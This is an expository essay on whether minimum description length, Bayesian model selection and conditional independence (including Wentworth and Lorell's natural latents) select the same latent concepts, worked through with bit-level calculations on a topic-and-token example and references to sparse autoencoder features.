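# Do Description Length and Conditional Independence Pick Out the Same Latent Concepts?

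## What is a latent concept, and why does choosing one need a criterion?

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that researchers don't observe directly but include in a model to explain what they do observe. For example, psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. Those answers are the observables, the variables X1, ..., Xn recorded in the data. A latent concept is a latent that stands for one idea, such as the trait behind a set of answers or the subject of a text. In statistics, psychology and machine learning, quite different latents can explain the same observations equally well, so choosing which concepts to use requires a criterion beyond fit to the data.

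Bollen (2002) reviews psychologists' definitions of latent variables in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* and finds that none fits every application. One informal definition treats latents as a device for data reduction, in which a few factors summarize many observables. Another, which psychometricians call local independence, requires latents to account for the association among the observables, so that none remains among people with the same latent values. Both definitions can exclude variables that a psychologist might want to call latent. Bollen gives the example of a questionnaire with three items on morale and three on sense of belonging, in which each answer influences the next. The answers stay associated even among people with equal morale and an equal sense of belonging, so neither trait qualifies under local independence, though both would if the answers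 didn't influence each other. The traits aren't data reduction devices either, because the researchers derived the items from a theory and weren't trying to summarize data. Bollen prefers a minimal definition, under which a variable is latent if the sample contains no values for it, as was the case for temperature before someone built an accurate thermometer.

### A running example, measured in bits

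Suppose a text has three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fair coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Given the topic, each token is chosen independently and with equal probability from two words: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. A reader sees only the tokens, so these are the observables X1, X2 and X3. The topic T is the obvious candidate for a latent.

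Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to transmit a variable's value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Each token is equally likely to be any of four words, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The topic's entropy is 1 bit. The three tokens can form sixteen equally likely sequences, eight for each topic, so their joint entropy is 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each token's choice between two words.

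Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for somebody who knows X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

A reader who knows the topic still doesn't know which of two words each token will be, so H(X1|T) = 1 bit. Any one word determines the topic, so H(T|X1) = 0.

Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Two of the tokens have a mutual information of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because seeing one token reveals the topic of the other and leaves its exact word open. For more than two variables there is total correlation, which *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018) credits to Watanabe's work of 1960:

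TC(X1, ..., Xn) = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1, ..., Xn)

Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are mutually independent. In the example it is 6 − 4 = 2 bits, even though the tokens share only the one-bit topic. Each of the three tokens contains the topic bit, so the sum of their separate entropies includes it three times, while the joint entropy includes it once, a difference of 2 bits.

Observables are conditionally independent given a latent if, once the latent's value is fixed, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities:

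p(x1, ..., xn | t) = p(x1|t) × ... × p(xn|t)

Given the topic animals, the first two tokens are "cat, dog" with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. If the topic is unknown, the probability is 1/8, twice the 1/16 that independent tokens would give. The topic accounts for all of this dependence, because the tokens are independent once it is known. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) measures the total correlation that remains given the latent, Σ H(Xi|T) − H(X1, ..., Xn|T). Here that is 3 − 3 = 0, so a 1-bit latent explains all 2 bits of total correlation.

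Their algorithm, CorEx, searches data for latents with this effect. They ran it on about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements from a personality test, and it sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the test's five traits. Because the test's designers had written the statements to fall into those groups, the result is good evidence that the method can recover a known structure, but much weaker evidence that the five traits are the right concepts for describing people.

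A Bayesian network expresses independence assumptions as a graph. As Heckerman (1996) defines it in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, it has two parts: a set of arrows between variables that never lead back to where they began, and, for each variable, a probability distribution given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The joint probability is the product of these pieces:

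p(x1, ..., xn) = Π p(xi | parents of xi)

Each missing arrow represents an independence. In the running example, an arrow runs from the topic to each token and none runs between tokens, so the tokens are independent given the topic. The topic animals followed by "cat, dog, cat" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

Several graphs can fit the same distribution. Heckerman builds a network for detecting credit card fraud from five variables: fraud, recent purchases of gas and of jewelry, and the cardholder's age and sex. Ordering the variables with fraud first gives a network with four arrows. Putting the jewelry purchase first and fraud last gives a network for the same probabilities with an arrow between every pair of variables, ten in all. The topic example can also be drawn without a topic variable, using only arrows from the first token to each of the other two, because one can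 tell from the first token whether the text concerns animals or tools.

Tokens rarely identify their topic so reliably, so a noisy version of the example is also useful. This version keeps two tokens and reduces each to the topic it appears to belong to. Each token indicates the wrong topic about 5.3% of the time, and the errors are independent. The tokens disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or 10%, of the time. Information theorists call this pair the doubly symmetric binary source. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives the error rate of each token as a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2, where p is the probability that the tokens disagree. The mutual information between the tokens falls to 0.53 bits, and the uncertainty about the topic after seeing a single token rises from zero to about 0.30 bits.

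### Different latents, identical predictions

Suppose an observer has collected enough pairs of noisy tokens to know the probability of each combination. Both tokens show animals 45% of the time, both show tools 45% of the time, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs 5% of the time. More data would not add to these four probabilities, and they don't determine how often each token fails to match the topic. The same probabilities would result if the first token were wrong 2% of the time and the second 8.3%. They would also result if the first token were never wrong and the second were wrong 10% of the time, in which case the supposed latent is just a copy of the first token.

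The data don't determine the number of topics either. Suppose 40% of texts are about animals, 40% are about tools, and 20% have no clear subject, so each of their tokens is equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the other. Both tokens then fall on the animal side in all the animal texts and a quarter of the unclear ones, which is again 45% of texts. The other three figures are also unchanged. This model has three topics and the original had two, but no number of token pairs could distinguish the two models. In all these models, the tokens are independent given the latent.

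Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularized the point that models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same falsifiable predictions. In their version, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the observables but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They also point out that concepts converge in practice far more than this freedom to choose latents would suggest. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be hopeless if they had to search through every latent compatible with their experience.

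Statisticians face this problem in practice when they ask whether depression is a matter of degree or something people either have or don't have. Bollen says that the data cannot always settle such questions. Part of the reason is that two standard models imply equivalent decompositions of the covariances, which measure how pairs of observables vary together. These are the factor model, whose latents are continuous, and the latent profile model, which sorts people into classes. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) describes this equivalence as well known. But the two models generally produce different estimates when fitted to the full joint distribution of the observables, so some of the ambiguity comes from looking only at covariances.

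Engineers face a similar choice when they combine several recordings of one event. In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) give the example of recording a speaker with a microphone and with sensors that track the tongue, lips and jaw. Both recordings contain the sounds of speech, and each has its own noise. Infinitely many divisions into a common part and private parts fit the same measurements, so "what the recordings have in common" has no meaning until somebody defines it.

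More observables can reduce the ambiguity in a latent variable model's parameters. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study a test with p yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent given a set of continuous traits. They leave the distribution of the traits unrestricted. They prove that, for almost every setting of the question parameters, any small enough change in those parameters can be offset by a change in the distribution of the traits, so that the predictions stay exactly the same. Fixing any finite number of moments of that distribution, such as its mean and variance, does not remove the ambiguity. But under regularity conditions the size of the ambiguity is at most C·exp(−c(log p)²) for some positive constants C and c, so it shrinks faster than any power of p as the test gets longer.

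That reassurance holds within one family of models, in which the number of traits and the curve relating traits to answers are given. Even there, if two uncorrelated traits, say verbal and arithmetical ability, account for the answers, then overall ability and the difference between the two abilities account for them equally well, once we adjust how each question depends on the traits. Cui and Xu measure ambiguity in a way that treats such pairs, which are rotations of each other, as the same. A psychologist who wants to name the traits has to choose between them, and usually does so with a simplicity criterion such as varimax, which picks the rotation with the simplest pattern of links between traits and questions.

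### Features in neural networks, and the criteria on offer

Researchers who try to read concepts out of a neural network have the same freedom. A network turns each input into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and a feature is a direction or subspace in those activations meant to represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In one common design, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, training minimizes the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty that pushes most features to zero on any given input. Many of the resulting features are easy to name, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but which features an SAE finds depends partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov,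 Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from GPT-2, an early language model, and varied only the random seed. A feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average; many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The features that failed to recur mattered little to the network's predictions, and they spanned much the same subspace in every run, though their individual directions differed. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features. A researcher with two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well therefore needs another criterion for judging whether a feature in one of them is good.

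Several criteria could supply that ground. Minimum description length (MDL) picks the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the bits used to describe the model and its latents. Bayesian model selection picks the model with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives the data after averaging over its parameters and latents. Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another given the latent, and a latent that meets this requirement is a mediator. Redundancy requires that any single observable be enough to work out the latent. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. Measures of common information measure in bits what two observables share, and the information theorist Aaron Wyner's measure is the least information that a mediator between them must carry.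 *Research directions in condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's condensation as a mathematical theory of how descriptions of the world divide into conceptual parts. Condensation scores a set of latents by the bits needed to answer questions about every subset of the observables.

People who use one of these criteria often describe it in terms of another. For example, Ver Steeg and Galstyan look for latents that leave as little correlation as possible among the observables, but they describe this as seeking "the simplest explanation that accounts for the most correlations", as though simplicity and independence were the same aim.

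## How does description length judge a latent variable, and does Bayesian model selection agree?

We need an exact measure of simplicity to decide whether simplicity and independence are the same aim. Minimum description length treats every model as a way to compress the data and measures its simplicity in bits.

### From probabilities to code lengths

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible outcome. Short strings are scarce, because a receiver has to know where each string ends: if one outcome gets the string 0, no other string can begin with 0. The Kraft inequality states the limit exactly. Code lengths L(x) are possible only if

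Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

The numbers 2^(−L(x)) therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution p yields a code with lengths of about −log₂ p(x) bits, so likely outcomes get short strings. Rounding to whole bits adds almost nothing per outcome when the code covers a long sequence as a whole. *Condensation*, an essay that popularizes Eisenstat's theory, gives the example of a birdwatcher who sees mostly starlings and so writes down the species only when the bird is something else.

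In the topic example, the best code for the three tokens takes 4 bits, their joint entropy. Somebody who believed the tokens to be independent would give every sequence probability 1/64 and spend 6 bits. The 2 wasted bits are the total correlation. A better model of the data is a shorter code for it, and this holds for any model that assigns probabilities. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, does without the probabilities.)

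### Three codes for a model with unknown parameters

The exact probabilities are usually unknown, so a model is a family of distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, and MDL needs a single code for the whole family. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description* (1978). *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the main codes that he and others have developed since.

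Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs of noisy tokens disagree. Encoding the first token of every pair takes 100 bits under any model considered here, so the models differ only in how many bits they need to specify which pairs disagree. If the tokens are independent, whether a pair disagrees is a fair coin flip, and specifying this for every pair takes 100 bits. If the tokens share a topic, disagreements occur at some unknown rate θ. A code built for a 10% rate would take 46.9 bits, but the receiver doesn't know the rate in advance.

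Rissanen's original solution was a two-part code, which transmits the parameter first and then the data. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on sixteen equally likely values for θ: 1/32, 3/32 and so on up to 31/32. Naming one takes 4 bits. The closest to 10% is 3/32, which encodes the disagreements in 46.9 bits, for a total of 50.9. A finer grid would fit slightly better, but naming a value would take more bits.

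A Bayesian mixture code transmits no parameter. It averages the probability of the data D over all values of θ, weighted by a prior w:

p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) w(θ) dθ

This is the marginal likelihood. Since it is a probability distribution over data sets, −log₂ p(D) is a code length, and with a uniform prior it comes to 50.6 bits. To see how the receiver manages without θ, we can write the marginal likelihood as a product of predictions, as Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, do:

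p(D) = p(D1) × p(D2|D1) × ... × p(Dn|D1, ..., Dn−1)

The sender and receiver start from the same prior and update it after each pair. If k of the first m pairs disagreed, both assign probability (k + 1)/(m + 2) to the next pair disagreeing and use that probability to code it. Their predictions start out poor and improve with more pairs, and the total description length includes the bits used for every pair.

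Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) starts from the best fit in hindsight. The maximized likelihoods of all possible data sets add up to more than 1, so no code can have those lengths. Dividing by their sum fixes this:

p_NML(D) = max_θ p(D|θ) / Σ_D′ max_θ p(D′|θ)

The log of the sum is the model's complexity. For any data, the code is longer than the best fit by this many bits, and no other code has a smaller excess in the worst case. Here the sum is about 13.2, so the complexity is 3.7 bits and the total is again 50.6. The two-part code is slightly longer because it allows the same disagreements to be sent with any of the sixteen values of θ, though the sender only ever uses one.

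All three codes save at least 49 bits compared with independence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says that if all models are equally probable beforehand, the most probable model is the one with the highest marginal likelihood. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and a saving of at least 49 bits makes it at least 2⁴⁹ to 1 in favor of a shared topic. The no-hypercompression inequality gives a similar guarantee without a prior. If data come from one fixed distribution, the probability that any given rival code is shorter than that distribution's own code by K bits or more is at most 2^(−K), so independent tokens would almost never allow a saving of 49 bits.

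### What a parameter costs

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates the marginal likelihood without the integral. The derivation begins with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a bell curve centered on its peak θ̂. The area under a bell curve has a known formula, so for a model M with k parameters

log p(D|M) ≈ log p(D|θ̂) + log w(θ̂) + (k/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

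where Σ is the covariance matrix of the bell curve and describes its width. Each new observation sharpens the peak, so Σ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and log det Σ is −k log n plus terms that don't grow. Dropping everything that stays constant as n grows leaves

log p(D|M) ≈ log p(D|θ̂) − (k/2) log n

where θ̂ can now be the value that fits best. The penalty has a simple reading as a code length. A sample of n observations determines a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so it makes sense to distinguish about √n values, and naming one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. For 100 pairs this is 3.3 bits, close to the 3.7 that the mixture code and NML actually spend. The derivation needs a single well-rounded peak, which models with hidden variables often lack.

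For regular models we can keep the constants and compare the two approaches directly. Grünwald and Roos give both expansions. Beyond the best fit, the Bayesian code costs

(k/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(θ̂) − log w(θ̂)

and NML costs

(k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ

plus, in each case, a remainder that vanishes as n grows. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data discriminate between neighboring parameter values. The two costs are equal if the prior is w(θ) = √(det I(θ)) / ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ, known as Jeffreys' prior. With any other prior that is continuous and positive everywhere, they differ by a bounded amount. That difference eventually stops mattering, because the cost of a superfluous parameter grows with log n and the cost of a wrong model grows with n itself. If the candidates are finite in number and one of them is true, then Grünwald and Roos report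 that both methods settle on the smallest true model in wide generality.

"Regular" models include the standard families, such as the normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions, as long as the best-fitting parameters are not near the edge of their range. Many latent variable models are not regular, and for these NML is often too hard to compute. Practitioners instead use two-part codes or approximations, such as those Kenji Yamanishi and collaborators developed for mixtures of normal distributions.

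### Priors and small samples

MDL and Bayesian selection differ most over the prior. Pure NML has no prior, but its normalizing sum is infinite even for a normal distribution with an unknown mean. MDL statisticians fix this by multiplying the likelihood by a "luckiness function", which looks like a prior but doesn't have to add up to 1 and doesn't express a belief. A statistician using MDL who gives extra weight to models with few variables may only hope that a small model will predict well enough for now, while expecting a larger one to predict better once there are more data. A Bayesian who assigns the same weights is committed to believing that the small models are probable.

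Bayesian model selection can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Lotfi and colleagues fit a normal distribution whose mean has a normal prior. Once that prior is wide enough, widening it further barely changes the predictions on new data but keeps lowering the marginal likelihood. Each doubling of the prior's width lowers the log marginal likelihood by about one bit, because the prior spreads its probability over twice as many values that the data rule out. For Bayesian networks, Grünwald and Roos report that the usual Bayesian scores fail when the prior suits the data badly, while scores based on NML perform about as well as the Bayesian score with a well-suited prior. Choosing a prior is even harder for neural networks, because their weights have no individual meaning to base it on. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that no theoretical evidence supports the usual choice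 of a normal distribution.

In 2022 this became part of a broader criticism. Researchers had begun to use the marginal likelihood to choose between neural network designs, and Lotfi and colleagues argued that it was the wrong measure for that purpose. It measures how probable the data were before any learning, whereas somebody who picks a trained network cares how well it predicts afterward. In one example, they fit models to 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine frequencies. A nine-frequency model fit the curve much better than a three-frequency model did, but its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9 against 53.8. The larger model had predicted better since about the 50th point, but not by enough to offset its poor early predictions. With more data, it caught up at the 297th point on average. A prior that made strong high frequencies unlikely removed the problem. Across 25 image-recognition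 networks, the approximate marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy under a narrow prior and negatively under wide ones, although the prior hardly affected the accuracy itself. That failure is partly due to the Laplace approximation, which penalizes large networks heavily.

Their partial remedy was to score only the later predictions. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that this conditional score can also choose the worse model when data are scarce, if the model whose prior suits the data is further from the truth. With enough data, all of these scores agree. An earlier theorem helps to explain the dispute. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set, including sizes that leave the model almost nothing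 to train on.

None of this favors MDL over Bayes, since an MDL code length also includes the bits used to encode the first observations. The criticism also matters less for choosing a latent concept than for choosing a network to deploy, because the aim in choosing a concept is to compare explanations. Sensitivity to the prior matters more, since few people have firm beliefs about the parameters of a latent variable they have just invented.

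### When every model is wrong

Both methods have trouble under misspecification, when none of the candidate models is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression in which the outcome depended on four variables. The candidate models used 0 to 50 variables, or up to 100 in a second run, and all assumed that the noise had the same spread everywhere. In fact, a coin flip decided whether each point was noisy or had exactly zero for every variable and for the outcome. Although the zero points lie exactly on the correct regression function, they led standard Bayesian inference to favor models with far too many variables, which predicted badly. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise did have the same spread everywhere, Bayesian inference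 did very well in both runs.

The cause is hypercompression. Many regression functions can agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so an average of their predictions is narrow at zero and wide away from it. The real data have this uneven spread but no single candidate does, so the average compresses the data better than the best candidate, even though the individual functions in it are poor. The no-hypercompression inequality rules this out only when the average is compared with the true distribution.

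Grünwald and van Ommen repair the problem by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1, which reduces the influence of the data relative to the prior. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by testing how well single parameter settings drawn from the posterior predict each next point, so that averaging can't hide bad settings. In one simulation it chose an η of about 0.4. It performed far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the example was "evilly chosen", but Grünwald and Roos cite work by de Heide that found the same problem in some real data sets, and add that MDL can fail in the same way. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites later work that extends the repair to more general regressions, as well as work that proposes alternatives, which change the loss function or use only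 part of the information in the data.

Grünwald and van Ommen also note that standard Bayes remains fine for anyone who only wants low log loss, meaning a short code. In their example, the code is short but doesn't identify the best model. No model of words and topics is exactly true, so anyone who infers concepts from a compressed description runs the same risk.

### Averaging a latent out, or sending it

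So far the unknown quantities have been parameters, which are the same for the whole data set. A latent usually has a separate value for each observation, as each text has its own topic. The marginal likelihood averages over these values too:

p(x) = Σ_t p(t) p(x|t)

What remains is a probability for the observables alone. Two models that give the observables the same probabilities therefore get the same score on any data set, however different their latents are. The alternative is a code that sends the topic first and then each token given the topic. Its average length, if the sender transmits the topic that produced the tokens, is

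H(T) + H(X1, X2|T) = H(X1, X2) + H(T|X1, X2)

Sending the latent therefore adds H(T|X1, X2) to the description length, which is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing all the observables. The table below shows both codes applied to the noisy-token models that make identical predictions.

| Latent | Bits per pair, latent averaged out | Bits per pair, latent sent |
|---|---|---|
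| A copy of the first token | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Two topics; tokens wrong 2% and 8.3% of the time | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Two topics; both tokens wrong 5.3% of the time | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Three topics, one of them "no clear subject" | 1.47 | 1.92 |

These figures treat the parameters as known. If the parameters have to be learned, Bayesian selection may penalize the three-topic model for having more of them. But the penalty depends on the priors for the parameters, and it can't separate two latents whose models assign the same probabilities to every data set.

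Sending the latent does separate the models, but the shortest code uses a copy of the first token, which is hardly a concept. The copy adds no bits because the tokens determine its value, as they do for every latent that is a function of the observables. The symmetric topic, which most people would consider the natural explanation, takes 0.13 bits more per pair. In the original example with three noiseless tokens, any single word reveals the topic, so this difference disappears and both codes take 4 bits.

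### Getting the bits back

Bits-back coding, which uses the choice of latent to carry part of another message, connects the two ways of counting. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) traces the method to Wallace (1990) and Hinton and van Camp (1993), and describes it as a thought experiment that Frey and Hinton put into practice in 1996.

Suppose a sender has to transmit a pair of noisy tokens, the first on the animal side and the second on the tool side, along with some unrelated bits. Given these tokens, the two topics are equally probable, so the sender uses the next unrelated bit to choose between them, with 0 meaning animals and 1 meaning tools. If the bit is 0, the sender encodes the topic animals and then the two tokens given that topic. Together these have probability 0.5 × 0.947 × 0.053 = 0.025, so they take 5.32 bits. The receiver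 decodes the topic and the tokens, works out that the two topics were equally probable, and infers from the choice of animals that the unrelated bit was 0. That bit no longer has to be sent separately, so the pair adds a net 4.32 bits to the transmission. This is −log₂ 0.05, exactly the length of the pair under the code that averages out the topic.

It works for any latent, because by Bayes' rule

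−log p(t) − log p(x|t) + log p(t|x) = −log p(x)

The first two terms are the numbers of bits needed to send the latent and the observables, and the third is the number of bits recovered. With full recovery, even the three-topic model drops from 1.92 bits per pair to 1.47. The sender needs some other bits to start with, and ordinary compression algorithms don't handle latents at all. The 2019 paper combined bits-back with a newer coding method, asymmetric numeral systems, to make it practical for models built from neural networks. *Bit-Swap* (Kingma, Abbeel and Ho, 2019) then made it more efficient for models whose latents depend on further latents.

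The refund is complete only if the sender can compute the exact probabilities of the latent given the observables. Large models have to use an approximation q(t|x), and Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, give the resulting loss: the code becomes longer by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact distribution to q, a measure of how far apart the two are. The average net length is then

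E_q[−log p(x|t)] + KL(q(t|x) ‖ p(t))

which is the quantity that variational autoencoders, a common type of neural latent variable model, minimize in training. If q puts all its weight on a single value of the latent, there is nothing for the waiting bits to decide. The refund is zero, and bits-back coding turns into a two-part code.

Approximation therefore brings back some of the preference among latents that exact averaging removes. If two models make identical predictions, the one whose latents are easier to infer from the observables gets the shorter code. This preference comes from the inference method, so a better approximation weakens it and exact inference eliminates it.

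## When does conditional independence single out one latent variable?

Description length barely distinguishes between latents that predict equally well, and when it does, it favors a copy of the first token. Conditional independence constrains the latent itself as well as the predictions, so it might distinguish between them.

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause. If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, for example, we suspect the power supply and not two bulbs that happened to fail together. Reichenbach's common cause C makes each of the events A and B more probable, and it also makes them independent:

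p(A, B|C) = p(A|C) × p(B|C)

The same equation must hold when C doesn't occur. Once we know the power failed, learning that one lamp is out gives us no further reason to think the other is out.

Latent class analysis, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed around 1950, sorts people into unobserved classes according to their answers to a questionnaire. It assumes that the answers are independent of one another within each class. This assumption, called local independence, is the same condition as mediation.

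### Why mediation is not enough

Reichenbach's equations have an unintended solution, which is the event A itself. Given that A has occurred, the probability of A and B together is the probability of B, and if A hasn't occurred, both sides of the independence equation are zero. A also makes itself certain and B more probable, as Reichenbach requires of a common cause. To exclude this solution, we have to add that a common cause is a separate, earlier event, but a joint probability distribution doesn't show which variables are causes. Similarly, in latent class analysis, an analyst who puts every distinct pattern of answers in its own class gets perfect local independence, because no variation remains within any class.

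In general, a copy of X1 always mediates between X1 and X2:

I(X1;X2|X1) = H(X1|X1) − H(X1|X1, X2) = 0 − 0 = 0

A copy of X2 also satisfies mediation, as does a copy of both variables, or the true topic of a text combined with an unrelated coin flip. Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information but doesn't limit what else it can contain, which is why every model of the noisy tokens satisfies it.

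Wentworth and Lorell add redundancy, which limits how much information the latent can contain. A latent L is redundant if L = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn) for some functions f1 to fn. In the approximate version, H(L|Xi) is at most some small ε for every i. Their example is the color of a bicycle in a photograph, which we can read off any small patch of the bicycle's frame. Redundancy is also too weak on its own, because a constant latent satisfies it trivially. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditional independence and redundancy. In the example with three noiseless tokens, the topic satisfies both exactly, but a copy of the first token isn't redundant, because the second token reveals the topic and still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the first token.

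Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each has enough molecules for a precise estimate of the temperature, both give nearly the same estimate, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we expect the details of one chunk to reveal almost nothing about the details of the other. The temperature is therefore also an approximate mediator. They offer this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors.

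### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if L is a mediator and L′ is a redundant latent, then L determines L′. Intuitively, X1 and X2 can share information only through L, and both contain L′, so L must contain L′ too.

For two observables the proof takes a few lines of information theory. The first step splits the uncertainty about L′ given L into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

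H(L′|L) = I(L′;X1|L) + H(L′|L, X1)

The last term is at most H(L′|X1), because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average. For the other term, adding X2 to L′ can only increase the information about X1, so

I(L′;X1|L) ≤ I(L′, X2;X1|L) = I(X1;X2|L) + I(L′;X1|L, X2)

The final term here is at most H(L′|X2), because no variable can reveal more about L′ than the uncertainty that X2 leaves. Putting the pieces together gives

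H(L′|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(L′|X1) + H(L′|X2)

The right-hand side is the mediation error of L plus the two redundancy errors of L′. If all three are zero, L′ is a function of L. If they are small, L leaves little uncertainty about L′.

If L is a natural latent, it is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. L is also a mediator itself, so it determines every other redundant latent and is the largest of them. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other, so they differ only in the names of their values, as when one uses "animals" and "tools" and the other uses 0 and 1. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives the same results for approximate natural latents, with "determines" replaced by "leaves little entropy in".

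Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin of unknown bias. Carol initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, and since they are independent given the bias, the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch's median is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, almost all from coins that are close to fair. Using 0.058 for both redundancy errors, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The inequality above treats the two errors separately, and one of them is zero, so the limit falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

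However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. Someone who knew only the first batch's median could still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact number of heads in the first.

### What two people can guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, assuming both latents are mediators. They use the theorem to show that she can be certain if her latent is natural, because a natural latent is a function of every mediator.

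The converse also holds, and its proof needs only the trivial mediators that make mediation useless as a criterion by itself. Bob might use a copy of X1, which is always a mediator. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X1. Bob might instead use a copy of X2, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X2. A latent that is a function of each observable is redundant. Alice therefore has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

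The converse is strong because it gives Bob so much freedom in choosing a latent. He can even choose a copy of an observable, which few people would use as a concept. If we knew that Bob preferred simple latents, or latents that treat the observables symmetrically, Alice might need only a weaker condition than redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly say that natural latents are the most general answer "absent further constraints".

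They suggest that scientists could use the result to make their concepts last. Suppose a theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and has a natural latent between them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and explains all the dependence between those parts must contain enough information to recover that latent, however different its other concepts are.

### When a natural latent exists

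For two observables, redundancy requires f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. An exact natural latent therefore needs a deterministic constraint between the observables, meaning a quantity that we can compute from either one with the same result. The observables must also be independent given this quantity. Any quantity that meets both requirements is a natural latent.

A single exception can break this constraint. The noisy tokens come in all four combinations of animal and tool. Because an animal token can appear with either kind, f2 must give the same value for animals and tools, so the only redundant latent is a constant. A constant leaves the tokens as dependent as they were, so no exact natural latent exists. The table gives the errors of several candidates in bits.

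| Latent | Dependence left, I(X1;X2\|L) | Doubt after first token, H(L\|X1) | Doubt after second token, H(L\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the first token | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Two topics; both tokens wrong 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three topics, one of them "no clear subject" | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The errors in each row add up to at least 0.47 bits, and the tokens share only 0.53 bits. The constant is the only one of these latents that Alice can guarantee will be a function of Bob's.

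Larger observables make it easier to infer the latent from each one alone. For example, if a text has 22 noisy tokens and each half counts as one observable, either half leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about which of two topics the text has. The topic is then natural for practical purposes. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate ones of this kind. In another of their examples, a system changes step by step until everything about its initial state is scrambled except some conserved quantity, which is an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the later one.

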